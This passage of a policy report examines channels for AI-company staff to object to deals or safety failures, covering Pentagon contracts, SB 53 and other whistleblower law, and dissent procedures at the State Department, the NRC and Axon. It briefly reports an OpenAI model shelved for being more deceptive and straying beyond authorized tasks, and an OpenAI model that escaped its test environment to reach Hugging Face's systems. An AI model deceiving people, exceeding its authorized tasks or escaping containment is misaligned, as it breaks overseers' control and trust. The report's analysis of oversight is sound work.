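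On Tuesday, 3 March, Altman told another company-wide meeting that rushing had been a mistake. He also said that OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. Staff might approve of the strike on Iran and object to the invasion of Venezuela, he said, but "you don't get to weigh in on that". It's hard to see how an army could work otherwise, but this means employees who care how the military uses the model have to win their argument while the company is negotiating, and in this case they had one afternoon to do so.

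OpenAI's cleared engineers are a partial exception, because they may see a forbidden use as it happens. The company could then terminate the contract for breach, but its published policy has no separate route for reporting concerns about classified work.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware work in OpenAI's robotics division, resigned within a week of the revision. According to The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*, she wrote that the company had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined" and called this "a governance concern first and foremost". She added that decisions like this were too important to rush. OpenAI replied that its red lines already ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) notes that the company also corrected press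 reports that she had run the whole robotics division. Kalinowski left after Altman had admitted the mistake and changed the text, neither of which resolved her complaint about how the company made the decision.

### Anthropic in court

Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers. It won the first case on 27 August 2026, when a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI.

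Anthropic lost the second on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

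Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considers authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This reasoning could weaken the case for strong internal channels. If a company gave a staff review body the power to restrict a military customer's access, the Pentagon might regard that body as the same kind of danger, and an executive who didn't want one can now cite the opinion. However, the judges were not considering such a body, and Anthropic's dispute concerned a policy its leaders had stated openly.

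Employees at other companies who urge a refusal now have to persuade their chief executive to risk similar punishment, which nobody at Google had to do over Project Maven.

### A release stopped by tests

In September 2026, without a public protest, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

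Internal review suits an unsafe release much better than a disputed sale, because no test can settle whether a company ought to sell to an army. For the release, OpenAI had a standard, a test and a deadline, and no engineer had to start the process by accusing her managers of recklessness. If executives had wanted to ignore the result, an employee could have reported that under the safety track, whose listed examples include gaps in alignment and in launch processes. OpenAI could also bear the consequences, since it had another model ready within about two months.

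Shelving the model is still good evidence that safety staff at OpenAI can hold up a commercial product. The company had an obvious interest in presenting the decision as proof of its caution, but it also gave up an autumn launch in a very competitive market. It's less clear what would have happened if the model had failed narrowly, or if no replacement had been nearly ready.

### Taking a concern to the outside assessors

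Both companies gave outside safety researchers access in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November) named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

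These assessors closely resemble the independent expert organization that the "right to warn" signatories asked for in 2024. But neither company's published policy lists them as a formal channel for staff concerns. OpenAI's policy lists internal teams and, outside the company, only government bodies. Anthropic's scaling policy lists the scaling officer, another executive and, in some cases, a board member. Both documents are older than the new arrangements, so the omission may only mean that the companies haven't updated them.

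Outside evaluators may have been able to use Anthropic's reporting channel before the company's employees could take concerns to those evaluators. AIWI noticed that Anthropic's first published reporting policy seemed to let research partners and evaluation organizations report breaches through the channel. A METR researcher, for example, could perhaps use it to report a broken commitment.

An engineer may well mention a worry informally to an assessor at the next desk, who could follow it up in tests. That would work best for concerns about a model's behaviour. An engineer worried about a customer would probably get sympathy but little else, because the assessors examine AI systems and have no stated role in approving sales. The engineer would also have to decide for herself whether her confidentiality agreement allows the conversation.

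## What the law protects and requires

Most of the laws that could protect employees of AI companies who object to a deal cover reports of violations and warnings of serious danger. None requires a company to reconsider a lawful sale because its staff think it is wrong, although American labour law sometimes protects employees who object together. California has the most detailed rules on reporting inside AI companies, but they fully protect only a fairly small group of staff.

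### Who and what SB 53 covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first such legislation in the United States. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other companies have probably qualified since, because training runs keep growing.

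The law gives its fullest protection to covered employees, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks courts may have to decide who qualifies. A broad reading would include everyone in information security, because one type of incident is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, while a narrow reading would include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks.

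Contractors do not qualify on either reading. Legislators removed them from the bill before passing it, according to a California Legislature analysis. AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of flaws, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to find them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

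A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
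- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- by evading the control of its developer or user

LawAI points out that this definition excludes a cyberattack directed by a person, however much damage it does. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A safety researcher therefore cannot rely on this part of the law if she fears that the Pentagon will lawfully use her company's model in strikes that kill hundreds of people.

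Covered employees can also report violations of the Act's rules. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had warned in 2025 that a company could skip its own safety protocol without breaking any law, and SB 53 closed that gap for large developers. Any employee can report such a breach, because California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of law. But the framework only has to deal with catastrophic risks, so breaking a promise elsewhere in company policy never to sell to a spy agency would not normally violate the Act.

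Some alarming failures also fall outside SB 53. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Act did not cover the incident. Under the Act, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

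### The anonymous process and the remedies

Every large frontier developer must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting these dangers and violations anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share each report and its response with its officers and directors, except those accused in that report. OpenAI's policy lets its compliance team choose which safety concerns to pass to a board committee, but the Act removes that choice for reports made through this process.

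The Act sets no deadline for completing an investigation and gives the people who receive reports no power to pause a release. A company could send its first monthly update after the model is on sale and still comply.

LawAI also found that the anonymous process and the ban on retaliation set different standards. An employee may use the process if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but the ban protects her only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. An employee whose suspicion is sincere but poorly supported could use the process properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if her manager punishes her. The ban also covers only reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or to outside assessors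 such as METR.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the penalty, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This should help employees whose managers rate them lower for raising a challenge, as managers did in Burris's experiments, because the company has to justify the low rating. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her lawyers' fees.

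The state's penalty for retaliation is small. LawAI puts the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every eleven minutes. The employee's lawsuit is a greater risk to the company.

Even a generous burden of proof does not help an employee whose concern the law does not cover. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the reason was that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Whoever is right, SB 53 probably would not have covered her warning, because harm to children from a consumer product does not fit any of the three kinds of catastrophic risk.

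No enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have become public by November 2026. That month, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, was still advising California on basic questions such as how detailed company frameworks should be. The attorney general must publish anonymized information about employee reports every year from January 2027, and until then outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has used the law. The main visible signs of compliance are the companies' own policies. OpenAI published its revised policy the month SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic's board receives the quarterly updates that the law requires of large developers.

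New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York already had a broader whistleblower law. LawAI notes that employees can use it to report a significant danger even if it threatens only one person.

### Protesting together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees, unionized or not, the right to engage in "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection", and bars employers from dismissing them for it. The Act excludes supervisors, and the Supreme Court has also excluded managers, so the directors and vice presidents who signed Google's April 2026 letter were probably not protected.

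A petition is plainly concerted, but it is harder to show that a protest about a customer is for employees' mutual aid or protection. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workers could distribute a newsletter about the federal minimum wage and a state labour law, although their employer controlled neither. It also said that some causes would be too remote from employees' interests as employees. Engineers who ask the company to drop a customer because its war is unjust are mostly talking about the customer. Their complaint is more clearly about working conditions if they object to being assigned to targeting software or want the right to decline such work.

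A carefully written letter can raise both a moral objection and a workplace grievance, which would give its signatories more protection. This pushes employees to present moral objections as workplace grievances, a form of the issue selling that Dutton and Ashford described. Managers may then answer only the grievance, for example by moving the objectors to another team.

A case against Google came close to deciding whether the law protects a protest about a customer. In 2021 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, was prosecuting claims that Google had fired employees for protesting its relationship with US Customs and Border Protection, Fortune (2021) reported. The hearings stopped while the two sides argued over whether the board could force Kent Walker, then Google's legal chief, to testify. Six current and former employees then settled privately, according to Reuters'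 *Google settles over firing of workers protesting immigration cloud deal* (2022), and the judge dismissed the case without ruling on the question.

The workers' lawyer told Reuters reporters Dave and Love that her clients were emotionally exhausted from fighting Google. Kathryn Spiers, one of the fired engineers, said "There is no real recourse," as quoted in OnLabor's *Today's News & Commentary* (2022).

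Workers protesting for a protected cause can still lose legal protection because of how they protest. In *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of strikers who had seized their employer's buildings. The board treats a short, peaceful stoppage on company premises more leniently. Since a 2005 case, *Quietflex*, it has weighed ten factors, including how long the workers stayed, whether they kept others from working and whether the employer told them to leave. Under this test, employees who spend ten hours in an executive's office and refuse to go would probably lose protection. The board also considers whether the workers had an adequate way to present their grievances, so a company with a working escalation channel may find it easier to defend a dismissal.

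Workers whom Google fired over the Project Nimbus sit-ins filed charges with the board in spring 2024, saying Google had retaliated against protected activity. No ruling or settlement seems to have become public since. Those who sat in would have to show that a protest about a cloud contract was protected and that they did not lose that protection by occupying the offices. Employees who say they were only bystanders have a better case on the second point. If the protest was protected, then under the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *Burnup & Sims*, Google could not defend the firings by showing that it was honestly mistaken about who had misbehaved.

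Employees cannot bring these cases to court themselves, so they depend on the board's general counsel to prosecute. The board lacked enough members to decide cases for most of 2025. In February 2026 it dropped its case on behalf of engineers fired by SpaceX and gave up its authority over the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX*. The labour law that now applies to SpaceX has no equivalent protection for collective action. When the board wins a case, workers get their jobs and lost pay back, but the employer pays no punitive damages.

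### The EU directive and the AI Act

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety and data protection. It also covers contractors, trainees, former staff and job applicants. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. A whistleblower can also go straight to a public authority. She can usually go to the press only if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

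Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, has extended the EU Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. To be protected before then, an employee needed to show that the same facts also breached a law the directive already covered. The European Commission, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, so for some months it invited reports from people who might not yet have been protected.

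An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An employee who reports today that such a system lacks proper human oversight may therefore be describing a breach of a rule that does not yet apply. In that case, she is protected only if she had reasonable grounds to believe the rule already applied.

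The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place. An employee in Paris therefore has little more protection than one in San Francisco if she objects to a military sale, although she is better protected if she raises concerns about most other risks.

Many of the DeepMind employees who campaigned in 2026 work in Britain, where the directive does not apply. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, British workers can report a danger to the health or safety of any individual, a much lower bar than SB 53's threshold of 50 people. The Act also voids any contract term that would stop them from making a protected report. Sofia Liguori and some of her British colleagues found a clause in their DeepMind contracts that barred them from criticizing the company for life. That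 clause could not have prevented an engineer from telling a regulator about a dangerous model, though the engineer might not have known that. It could still have applied to an interview about a deal the engineer merely thought immoral.

### The federal bill

No federal law specifically protects AI employees. In May 2025 three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. None of these proposals had become law as of late August, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to improve them. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will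 lapse.

Under the Grassley bill, employees could report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without having to predict 50 deaths. Companies could not use agreements signed in advance to force disputes over retaliation into private arbitration. According to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill could still leave out employees who report violations of state AI law, and evaluators whom companies hire to test frontier models.

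A broader House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), has its own whistleblower section. But it would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the override applied to SB 53's employment provisions, employees could gain a broader right to report dangers but lose California's anonymous process and monthly updates.

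### When the work is classified

Secrecy law restricts whom an employee can tell, even when she is reporting a crime. Under the Espionage Act, giving national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it can be a felony, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. SB 53 lists California's attorney general as a proper recipient of reports, but that does not entitle the attorney general's staff to read classified files. A colleague on the company's review body may not be entitled to read them either.

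The executive order that governs classification prohibits officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of law. An employee who thinks officials have done this can formally challenge the classification, but she must comply with it while the challenge is pending.

She does have some lawful ways to report concerns. A federal statute protects defence contractors' employees who report certain problems, including violations of law related to a defence contract and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. It covers reports to the Pentagon's inspector general, a member of Congress or the company manager responsible for investigating. The statute excludes work for intelligence agencies, where a separate law protects reports to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. Neither law authorizes her to give classified details to someone who lacks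 clearance. Inspectors general do not settle policy disputes, so they would do little about an objection to a lawful use.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract might therefore prevent a company from sharing an anonymous report with all its directors. The word "strictly" suggests a narrow exception, but no court seems to have interpreted it yet.

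Most employees who protested the deals at Google and OpenAI probably held no classified information. An engineer who hears over lunch that her company plans to sell to an army is usually bound by her confidentiality agreement, and breaking it can get her fired or sued but not imprisoned.

### Three concerns under these laws

| Concern | California | National Labor Relations Act | EU | Federal bill, if passed |
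|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden safety failure | Protected if it breaks SB 53, or if a covered employee sees a catastrophic risk | Only for staff acting together over their own working conditions | Protected if it breaches the AI Act | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific |
| A sale that breaks company policy | Only if it also breaks a law, including the duty to follow the safety framework | As above | Only if it also breaks EU law | Only if it also breaks a federal law or creates such a danger |
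| A lawful military contract that staff think wrong | Not protected | Possibly, for a group that objects to doing the work | Not protected | Only for a warning of danger |

Suppose a large developer publishes a report claiming that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and hides tests showing that it can. The law would protect any employee in California who reported the false statement to the attorney general, and would also protect a safety researcher who reported the danger itself. A contractor who ran the tests would not be protected in either case. An employee in Dublin could report the matter to the European Commission, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

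Employees who report a sale that breaks company policy have to find a law that the sale also breaks if they want legal protection. If a listed company tells investors that it never sells tools for mass surveillance and then does, an employee who reports the sale might be protected under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers reports of fraud against shareholders. In the Unit 8200 case, Microsoft stored the data in the Netherlands, so an employee there could perhaps have reported a breach of EU data protection law. If no such law applies, the employee has only the company's promise not to retaliate.

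The engineer who opposes selling a model to a defence ministry objects that it makes too many mistakes to be used near a weapon, and that the company should not sell it for this use even if it made none. The law treats these objections differently. If the buyer is the Pentagon and her company is already a defence contractor, the law might protect her when she warns the Pentagon's inspector general about the mistakes, though it is less clear whether a danger to civilians abroad counts as a danger to the public. The second objection is not a report of anything illegal or unsafe. Labour law may protect her and her colleagues if they raise it together and do not want to do the work, but if she emails it to the chief executive on her own behalf, her employer could probably dismiss her for it in nearly every American state.

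## Dissent procedures at the State Department, the US nuclear regulator and Axon

American diplomats who object to a lawful foreign policy can write to the secretary of state through the Dissent Channel and expect a reply, unlike engineers who object to a lawful sale. The State Department has run the channel for more than fifty years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a more elaborate procedure for staff who think it has made a technical mistake. Axon, the company that makes Taser stun guns, relied on a board of outside advisers until most of them resigned in 2022. More is publicly known about all three than about any AI company's channel, though the public record covers their rules much better than their results.

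### The Dissent Channel

The State Department's dissent channel came out of an argument over the Vietnam War. In 1970 more than 50 diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and it leaked while they were still collecting signatures. According to AFSA, President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire them all. The department did not fire them, but they came under intense pressure to keep quiet.

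In February 1971 the State Department announced that officers could submit dissenting statements without penalty, but it did not say who had to read them. Instructions issued that November still did not require anyone to act, and the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected. In April 1972, more than a year after the announcement, the department made the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary's in-house advisers, responsible for distributing and answering dissents.

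Under the State Department's 1998 rules, any US citizen on the regular staff can submit a dissent, but contractors, retired diplomats and foreign nationals cannot. Staff should try ordinary channels first, but they don't need anyone's approval to dissent. An ambassador who receives a dissent must forward it promptly, and forwarding it does not imply agreement.

Policy Planning immediately copies the message to the secretary, the deputy secretary and three others, including the chair of the Open Forum. The office must acknowledge the message within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The Open Forum's chair must clear the reply, so someone outside Policy Planning can object if it lacks substance, but the rules provide no appeal.

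Employees who send dissent messages give their names, but the State Department restricts who may learn them. Anyone who retaliates against a sender or reveals who wrote a message faces discipline up to dismissal, and the inspector general investigates complaints. Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, had no such detailed protection when he sent a dissent telegram in April 1971 over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. It did not change US policy, and the department soon recalled Blood to a personnel job in Washington.

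### Four messages and what followed

| Message | Signatories | Request or objection | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, 1993 | About a dozen officials | Military action against Bosnian Serb forces | NATO began sustained bombing more than two years later |
| Syria, 2016 | 51 officials | Air strikes on the Syrian government's forces | Secretary John Kerry met some signatories, but President Obama did not order the strikes |
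| Travel ban, 2017 | About 1,000 | Opposition to barring visitors from seven mostly Muslim countries | The White House press secretary said dissenters should "get with the program" or go |
| Kabul, July 2021 | 23 embassy staff | Faster evacuation before an expected collapse | Secretary Antony Blinken read it, and Kabul fell 33 days later |

The Bosnia letter, usually counted as a Dissent Channel message, is the one supporters can most plausibly call a success. But by the time NATO bombed in 1995, Bosnian Serb forces had massacred thousands of people at Srebrenica, which surely did more to change minds in Washington than a letter written two years earlier. The government later rewrote the travel ban, but courts had already blocked it.

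The Kabul message is the best test of how quickly the procedure works. The city fell 23 working days after embassy staff sent the message, a week before the shorter of the normal deadlines for a reply. Blinken did not wait for the deadline, and told senators that he had factored what he read into his thinking and actions. On 14 July, the day after the staff wrote, the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had helped the United States. Officials must have been planning the flights before the message arrived, so it may have hastened the evacuation but can't have started it.

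The Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises Congress, concluded from the few public messages that dissents may rarely affect foreign policy. AFSA's history, by a department historian and a diplomat who used to oversee the channel, argues that dissents do affect policy. The two write that messages have prompted policy reviews, shifted timetables and influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. Both are well placed to know, but their recent examples are classified, so readers have to trust them. Leaked messages also tend to come from people who failed to persuade anybody privately, and the four famous messages are a poor sample of the 404 in the department's retired files.

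State Department staff use the Dissent Channel sparingly. They sent an average of nearly nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. According to Government Executive's *Decades of Dissent* (2003), the department received four dissents in two months around the invasion of Iraq, and three career diplomats resigned in protest during the same period. The channel did not bring every serious doubt into the open. POGO cites interviews in which top diplomats and military officials told a government investigator that they had profound doubts about the war in Afghanistan. The public learned of those doubts only in 2019, after the Washington Post published the interviews.

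Dissents have also not always stayed confidential. The Syria and travel ban dissents reached the press, and in 2023 a House committee subpoenaed the Kabul message. The department resisted, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissenters, then let committee members read it with the names removed. A company could not refuse a court's or legislature's demand for its dissent files either, so it should not promise staff absolute secrecy.

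### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The dissent channel still exists in the State Department's written rules. *Post Organization* (2026), a manual chapter revised in April, allows embassy staff to use it "without fear of pressure or penalty", although that passage dates from 2006. Another State Department chapter, on public statements, exempts views sent through the channel from the review required for employees' public remarks.

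Its administration is less certain. In April 2025 the State Department (2025) marked the manual's entries for the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum as "under review". These offices answer dissents and check the answers. The government also dismantled its foreign aid agency, USAID, as Fortune reported, which removed a large group of people who had been entitled to write dissents.

A February 2025 executive order made failure to faithfully carry out the president's foreign policy grounds for dismissal. The dissent channel's rules have always distinguished writing a dissent from refusing to carry out policy, but a diplomat deciding whether to sign one in 2026 might reasonably wonder whether her managers would do the same.

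### How the nuclear regulator hears an objection

The NRC has separate routes for objections before and after a decision. Staff who disagree with a draft document on its way to approval can use the non-concurrence process. Once the agency has taken a position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion. The opinion can be about legal or policy matters as well as technical ones, as long as it concerns the NRC's mission.

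The NRC (2023) asks an employee with a differing professional opinion to discuss the problem informally first. She then fills in a form stating the position she disputes, why it matters for safety, what could happen if the agency ignores her and what it should do instead. She can also list people she would like on the panel, in order of preference.

The panel normally has three members, including one from the submitter's list. A senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, chairs it. No member should have authority over the submitter, and where possible none should have helped form the disputed position. This gives her a sympathetic or at least trusted reader on the panel, but not a majority.

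Before investigating, the panel writes a short summary of the issues and sends it to the objector for agreement. This guards well against a common way of dismissing an objection, which is to answer a weaker one. But the panel will not normally consider points outside the agreed summary.

The panel's report is only advisory. An office director, a regional administrator or one of their deputies makes the decision and has to give her the reasons in writing. The 2023 targets were:

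| Step | Business days |
|---|---|
| Screen the submission | 10 |
| Try to settle the dispute informally | 10 |
| Appoint a panel | 10 |
| Investigate and write the report | 75 |
| Decide | 30 |
| **Total** | **135** |

An employee who disagrees with the result has 15 business days to appeal to the NRC's top staff official, or to the commissioners if the office concerned reports directly to them. Whoever hears the appeal aims to answer within 77 business days. An employee who uses every stage could wait more than ten months even if everyone meets the targets. Contractors cannot appeal.

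The NRC posts closed cases on an internal website. If the submitter asks for public release, managers decide how much of the file to publish, and she can have her name removed. She can keep her identity from the panel throughout by asking a manager to file for her. Fully anonymous submissions go to other offices. She may work on her case during office hours but must keep doing her assigned tasks, including any that follow from a decision she opposed.

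### From 135 days to 21

The NRC often missed its targets. In an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes and confirmed from the agency's tracking data that both were slow. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) still recommended faster answers, as well as ways to settle disputes without escalating them.

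In March 2026, the agency set new targets of 11 to 21 business days for a differing professional opinion and 11 to 15 for a non-concurrence, which had historically taken 59 (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). Reviewers now work on a case full time instead of fitting it around their ordinary duties. They first rank the issue by its importance for safety and check whether the agency has already dealt with it. In two trials of the faster non-concurrence process, they finished in an average of 7.5 business days.

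Congress and the White House had both pressed the NRC to license reactors faster, which is a reason for some suspicion that quicker reviews may dismiss dissents without properly considering them. Two trials are too few to tell. But much of the old delay seems to have come from busy people not getting to the file, and removing that delay does no harm.

### Did the objections change anything?

The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions filed since 2004. One had been withdrawn and 24 had received decisions, but the NRC did not report how many submitters had won. Managers interviewed for Harrison's review largely agreed that they would keep both processes even if neither ever changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to be heard.

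The Columbia nuclear plant in Washington State shipped radioactive waste illegally, and the NRC then inspected how the plant's owner had responded. An NRC employee objected that the inspectors had been too easily satisfied. A panel reviewed the objections one at a time in the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018). It interviewed the leader of an earlier inspection, who thought that several failings had contributed to the shipment. The panel found that the disputed inspection report also mentioned some of these, including poor procedures for cleaning the spent fuel pool and inaccurate survey records.

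The panel wrote that it "could not understand the rationale" for accepting the owner's review of how far the problem extended, and found the employee's point substantiated. That is an unusually blunt finding for staff to make about their own agency. But the panel only advises, and it reports before the manager decides, so its report does not show that the NRC corrected the inspection.

An older case did change the agency's research. In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected to new criteria that let reactors keep running with some cracked steam generator tubes, which can release radioactive material if they burst. The NRC eventually asked its standing committee of outside reactor experts to act as the panel. In 2001, about ten years after Hopenfeld objected, the committee concluded that plants could keep using the criteria but that several of his concerns needed more study.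 The NRC left the criteria in place and added those concerns to its steam generator research plan.

A dispute at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona was much more urgent. One of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test in late 2016. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with a single generator, and the NRC extended this to 21 days and then 62. Staff filed differing professional opinions against the extensions. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, summed up the result as "you are right, but wrong". Lochbaum was then a nuclear safety campaigner at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a regular critic of the agency. Even a clear win might have come too late. A 21-day review could have finished in time, but one that took the full 135 business days would have ended about four months after the 62 days ran out.

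Staff can influence a decision more easily if their objection arrives with the proposal. In early 2026 NRC officials wanted to change how inspectors decide whether a finding is serious enough to record, and somebody filed a non-concurrence. The officials described the objection in their paper to the commissioners. The commissioners approved the changes anyway on 25 March (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*), but they knew of the objection before they voted. Google's staff could not be sure in 2026 that the people with the final say knew of their objections before deciding.

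### Fear of reprisal at the NRC

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission forbids reprisals against employees who dissent and tells managers not to count dissent against them in performance reviews. Surveys of how well these protections work are hard to reconcile.

In 2014 the NRC surveyed the 12 people who had filed differing professional opinions and still worked there. Nine answered, and all nine said management had heard their views. Eight said they had been treated fairly, seven said their managers were supportive, and six said they had received an award. The survey left out anyone who had quit over a bad experience, so the results probably look better than they should. Among all NRC staff, 18% worried that using the process could harm their careers, and another 46% were unsure.

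People who had used the non-concurrence process were far less happy. In a 2013 survey reported in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three quarters said they received poor performance reviews after objecting, and 63% felt excluded from work activities. A quarter thought they had been passed over for promotion, and a quarter said that supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. These objectors were holding up a document their own managers wanted to issue, which may have annoyed people more than reopening an old decision would. An employee who objects to a pending AI contract is in a similar position.

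A later study by the agency, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that fear of reprisal may keep staff from raising concerns, but that the data did not conclusively show reprisal to be pervasive. The NRC blacked out the figures for staff who had filed objections because there were so few of them. Utility Dive reported that everyone who responded in 2016 had been excluded and passed over. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, warned that "everyone" might be one person. He put more weight on a 2015 agency-wide survey, in which only 68% of staff felt able to raise any concern.

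The NRC Office of the Inspector General's 2000 audit, *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, notes that reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had all found this fear. Three decades of rules, awards and training have evidently not removed it, so a paragraph in an AI company's staff handbook is unlikely to do so.

### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018. Its dozen members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Unlike Google's outside council of 2019, the board lasted long enough to advise on products. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members said they had influenced some of the company's decisions. Axon had kept facial recognition off its police body cameras on the board's advice, and had created a community group to comment on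 its products.

Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon proposed a narrow pilot study in which police would use the drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 to recommend against the pilot.

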